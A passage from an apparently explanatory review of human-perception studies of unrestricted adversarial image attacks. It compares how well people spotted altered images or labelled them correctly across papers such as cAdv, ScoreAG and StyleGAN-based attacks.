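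But the robust classifier cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik tested attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50, and people still mistook the original for the altered picture in only 2.6% of pairs for Natural Color Fool and 16.9% for cAdv.

The 16.9% for cAdv is also far below the figure in the paper that introduced the attack, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. In that study, 598 online workers saw pairs of pictures for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the cAdv version 47.6% of the time, close to chance. The two studies may have used different attack settings, but the question probably matters too. People can find a recoloured car realistic and still pick it out when asked which picture a computer has changed.

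Fazlija and colleagues argue that their results do not depend on the choice of classifier. They ran the altered images through four ordinary networks and found almost no correlation between how real an image looked and how many of the networks it fooled. But all of these images were made to fool the robust classifier, so the test does not show how visible the changes would be in attacks on an ordinary network.

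### Do people still see the right object?

SCOOTER did not test its first condition, because nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed. For many security purposes that condition matters more than the third, since an attack on an automatic filter can succeed even if a person would notice something odd.

The clearest evidence on labels comes from *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), which introduces a diffusion attack called ScoreAG. Sixty people labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of each kind, and could answer "Other / I don't know". The table compares the majority's answer with the classifier's:

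| Images | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Real photographs altered by the attack | 2% | 94% |
| Generated pictures, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated pictures, with the attack | 0% | 70% |

The 94% for altered photographs is encouraging, but the changes were fairly small. Their average L2 size was 0.68, above the common bound of 0.5 but below the bound of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues used on the same dataset. The result provides little evidence about attacks that recolour or redraw a whole picture.

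People did much worse on pictures generated from scratch, and with only 50 images the true figure could be between about 56% and 81%. Part of the drop may come from the researchers keeping only pictures that the classifier got wrong, which also favours pictures in which the generator had drawn the wrong thing.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a much better result for attacks that adjust the inputs of StyleGAN, an image generator. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 pictures, and the majority chose the correct label for 99.2% of them. The pictures came from only 12 classes (ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object), which may have made the task easier.

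Majority votes can also hide a lot of disagreement. Song and colleagues found that most people read their generated digits as intended, but across their datasets, all five workers agreed on only about half of the pictures.

Label tests also let researchers compare attacks fairly. On MNIST, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik tuned each attack until people still recognised the original digit in about 90% of the altered images, then compared success rates. Against an adversarially trained network, PGD succeeded on 25% of images and StAdv on 29%. AdvPP succeeded on all of them, partly because it discarded failed attempts and tried again.

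A similar test on ImageNet would be harder to run, because non-experts would struggle to tell many of its 1,000 classes apart. Raters could instead choose between the correct label and the classifier's wrong one, with example pictures of each. Such a test is most important for ACA, because Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.
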